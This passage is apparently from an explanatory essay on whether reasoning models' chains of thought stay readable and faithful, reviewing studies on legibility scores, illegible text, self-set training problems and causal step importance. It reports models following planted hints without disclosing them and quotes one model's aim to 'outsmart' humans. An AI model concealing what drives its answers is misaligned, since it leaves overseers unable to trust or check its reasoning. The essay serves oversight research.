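Reasoning can be written in readable sentences without being a usable explanation. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models could use a stronger model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, gave two small models openings of different lengths from each, and had them finish the problem. The score is the small models' accuracy averaged over all the lengths. For example, if they are right 20% of the time after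 a quarter of the text, 30% after half, 60% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, the score is 50%.

More accurate models tended to score lower on this measure, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12, although Emmons and colleagues had rated its text 99.7% legible. It may write clear sentences but skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were large exceptions to the trend, tying for third in accuracy and placing first and third on this measure. The 12 models also differ in size, design and every stage of training, so the correlation can't be attributed to RL.

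These studies cover few of the strongest models, because the companies that build them usually publish only summaries of the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini for this reason. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a very strange passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning, obtained by the testing organisation METR, that includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Such passages show that a leading model sometimes reasons illegibly, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

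### Models that set their own problems

R1-Zero still learned from problems that people had collected. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed those problems in *Absolute Zero*. Their model invents short programming puzzles, a computer runs the code to establish the right answers, and the model then tries to solve them. The reward for inventing a puzzle is 1 minus the model's success rate at solving it, or 0 if the model always or never succeeds. A puzzle solved in two of eight attempts therefore gives a reward of 0.75. This is about as close as a language model has come to AlphaZero's way of learning, though, like R1-Zero, it starts from a network trained on human text.

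The reward again covers only answers and format, yet the examples that Zhao and colleagues present are easy to follow. The model tries an input, works through the program line by line, notices that the result is wrong and tries another. It also writes its plans as comments between lines of code, without being asked to. One version, trained from a Llama model, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This is worrying, but the researchers noticed it because the reasoning was legible. Selected examples are weak evidence of how readable the reasoning is in general, but they show that training without human-provided problems doesn't necessarily make it unreadable.

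### Shorthand, residue or accident?

When a model's written reasoning becomes strange because the model is using a private shorthand that helps it think, developers will be under pressure to keep the shorthand. They can train the strange text away without making the model perform worse if the text does nothing.

The best evidence for useful shorthand concerns mixed languages. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) forced a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to answer Chinese questions only in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the MATH500 problems but improved on a set of Chinese exam questions. So mixing languages can help, but the model also did it where it didn't help. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people switch languages too, so this may not be a departure from human language.

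For text that is illegible in any language, they cite Jose's finding that models did considerably worse when the illegible parts of their reasoning were removed. The problem with the hosting service casts doubt on the results for R1, though not necessarily on those for other models. On questions where the original service had produced highly illegible text, 78% of R1's answers were wrong, compared with 48% on the same questions with the new service. Jose replied that a model might still benefit from illegible text even if readable reasoning would have helped it more. Both can be true, because deleting an illegible passage is a different test from replacing it with a readable one.

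Others think the odd text is a harmless by-product of training. OpenAI's model o3 learned to produce strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the online discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one writer suggests that o3's style drifted simply because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. An efficient code would be unlikely to repeat a word twice in a row. The writer's explanation is plausible for the repetitions, but nobody can tell just by looking at a word whether the model uses it in its reasoning.

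Strange text may also begin as an accident. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes short bursts of apparently random text in a model's reasoning. These bursts are unrelated to the words before them and mostly have little effect on what the model writes afterwards. They tend to occur where the model was already less certain what to write next. A language model picks each word partly at random, so it occasionally picks a very unlikely one. If the answer is still correct, RL reinforces the whole attempt, including the random text, which can then become more common even if it was never useful. The developers believe this happened in their model.

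The three explanations may each be right about different models. Rewarding consistent language reduced performance only slightly, which is evidence against the idea that R1-Zero's mixed languages were a shorthand it relied on heavily.

### Readable steps may not show what produced the answer

Even perfectly clear reasoning may misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give an example from a geometry problem. At one point the model wondered whether it had made an error in setting up the problem. Later it wondered whether the error was in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences look equally important. To find out whether they were, the researchers stopped the model before and after each step, let it finish the problem 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer:

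importance = success rate after the step − success rate before it

The first sentence made no difference. The second raised the rate from about 52% to 94% (an importance of 0.42) because it led the model to find a wrong sign.

The researchers then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Special training helped a lot when the final answer was wrong but only a little when it was right.

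A low score on this measure doesn't prove that a step is unnecessary. If a model always carries out a long division correctly, its success rate is 100% before and after every line, so no line counts as important, even though the model may need to write all of them. But the result does show that someone who understands every word of a chain of thought can still be badly wrong about which parts mattered.

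Written reasoning can also leave out the real reason for an answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers added a hint to the question, such as an expert's supposed opinion. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it, so readers could not detect its influence from the reasoning, however well written it was. Emmons and colleagues expect such omissions to matter less on hard problems, where the model can't succeed without writing down its working.

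Making a model's reasoning more readable may even make it more misleading. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero because people preferred first-person reasoning and trained it to write that way. DeepSeek-AI warns that this style may invite more trust than is warranted, and that it mostly reflects the developers' choices. Training a model to sound like a person thinking aloud makes its text more pleasant to read, but doesn't ensure that the text describes the model's computation more accurately.

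### What reasoning without words would remove

All of this assumes that the model writes its reasoning down. Silver and Sutton expect non-human forms of thought to be more efficient. One candidate is latent reasoning, in which a model passes activations instead of words to its next step. Emmons and colleagues list latent reasoning among the changes that could leave people unable to follow a model's reasoning.

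Losing the text entirely would be worse than losing a readable style, because developers could no longer reward consistent language or rewrite examples. Readers without access to the network's activations would see only the answer, and researchers with access would have to rely on probes and interventions, as they did with the Sokoban agents. Researchers can at least draw a Sokoban agent's box-pushing route on the game board, but they have no similar way to display reasoning about a legal contract or a medical diagnosis.
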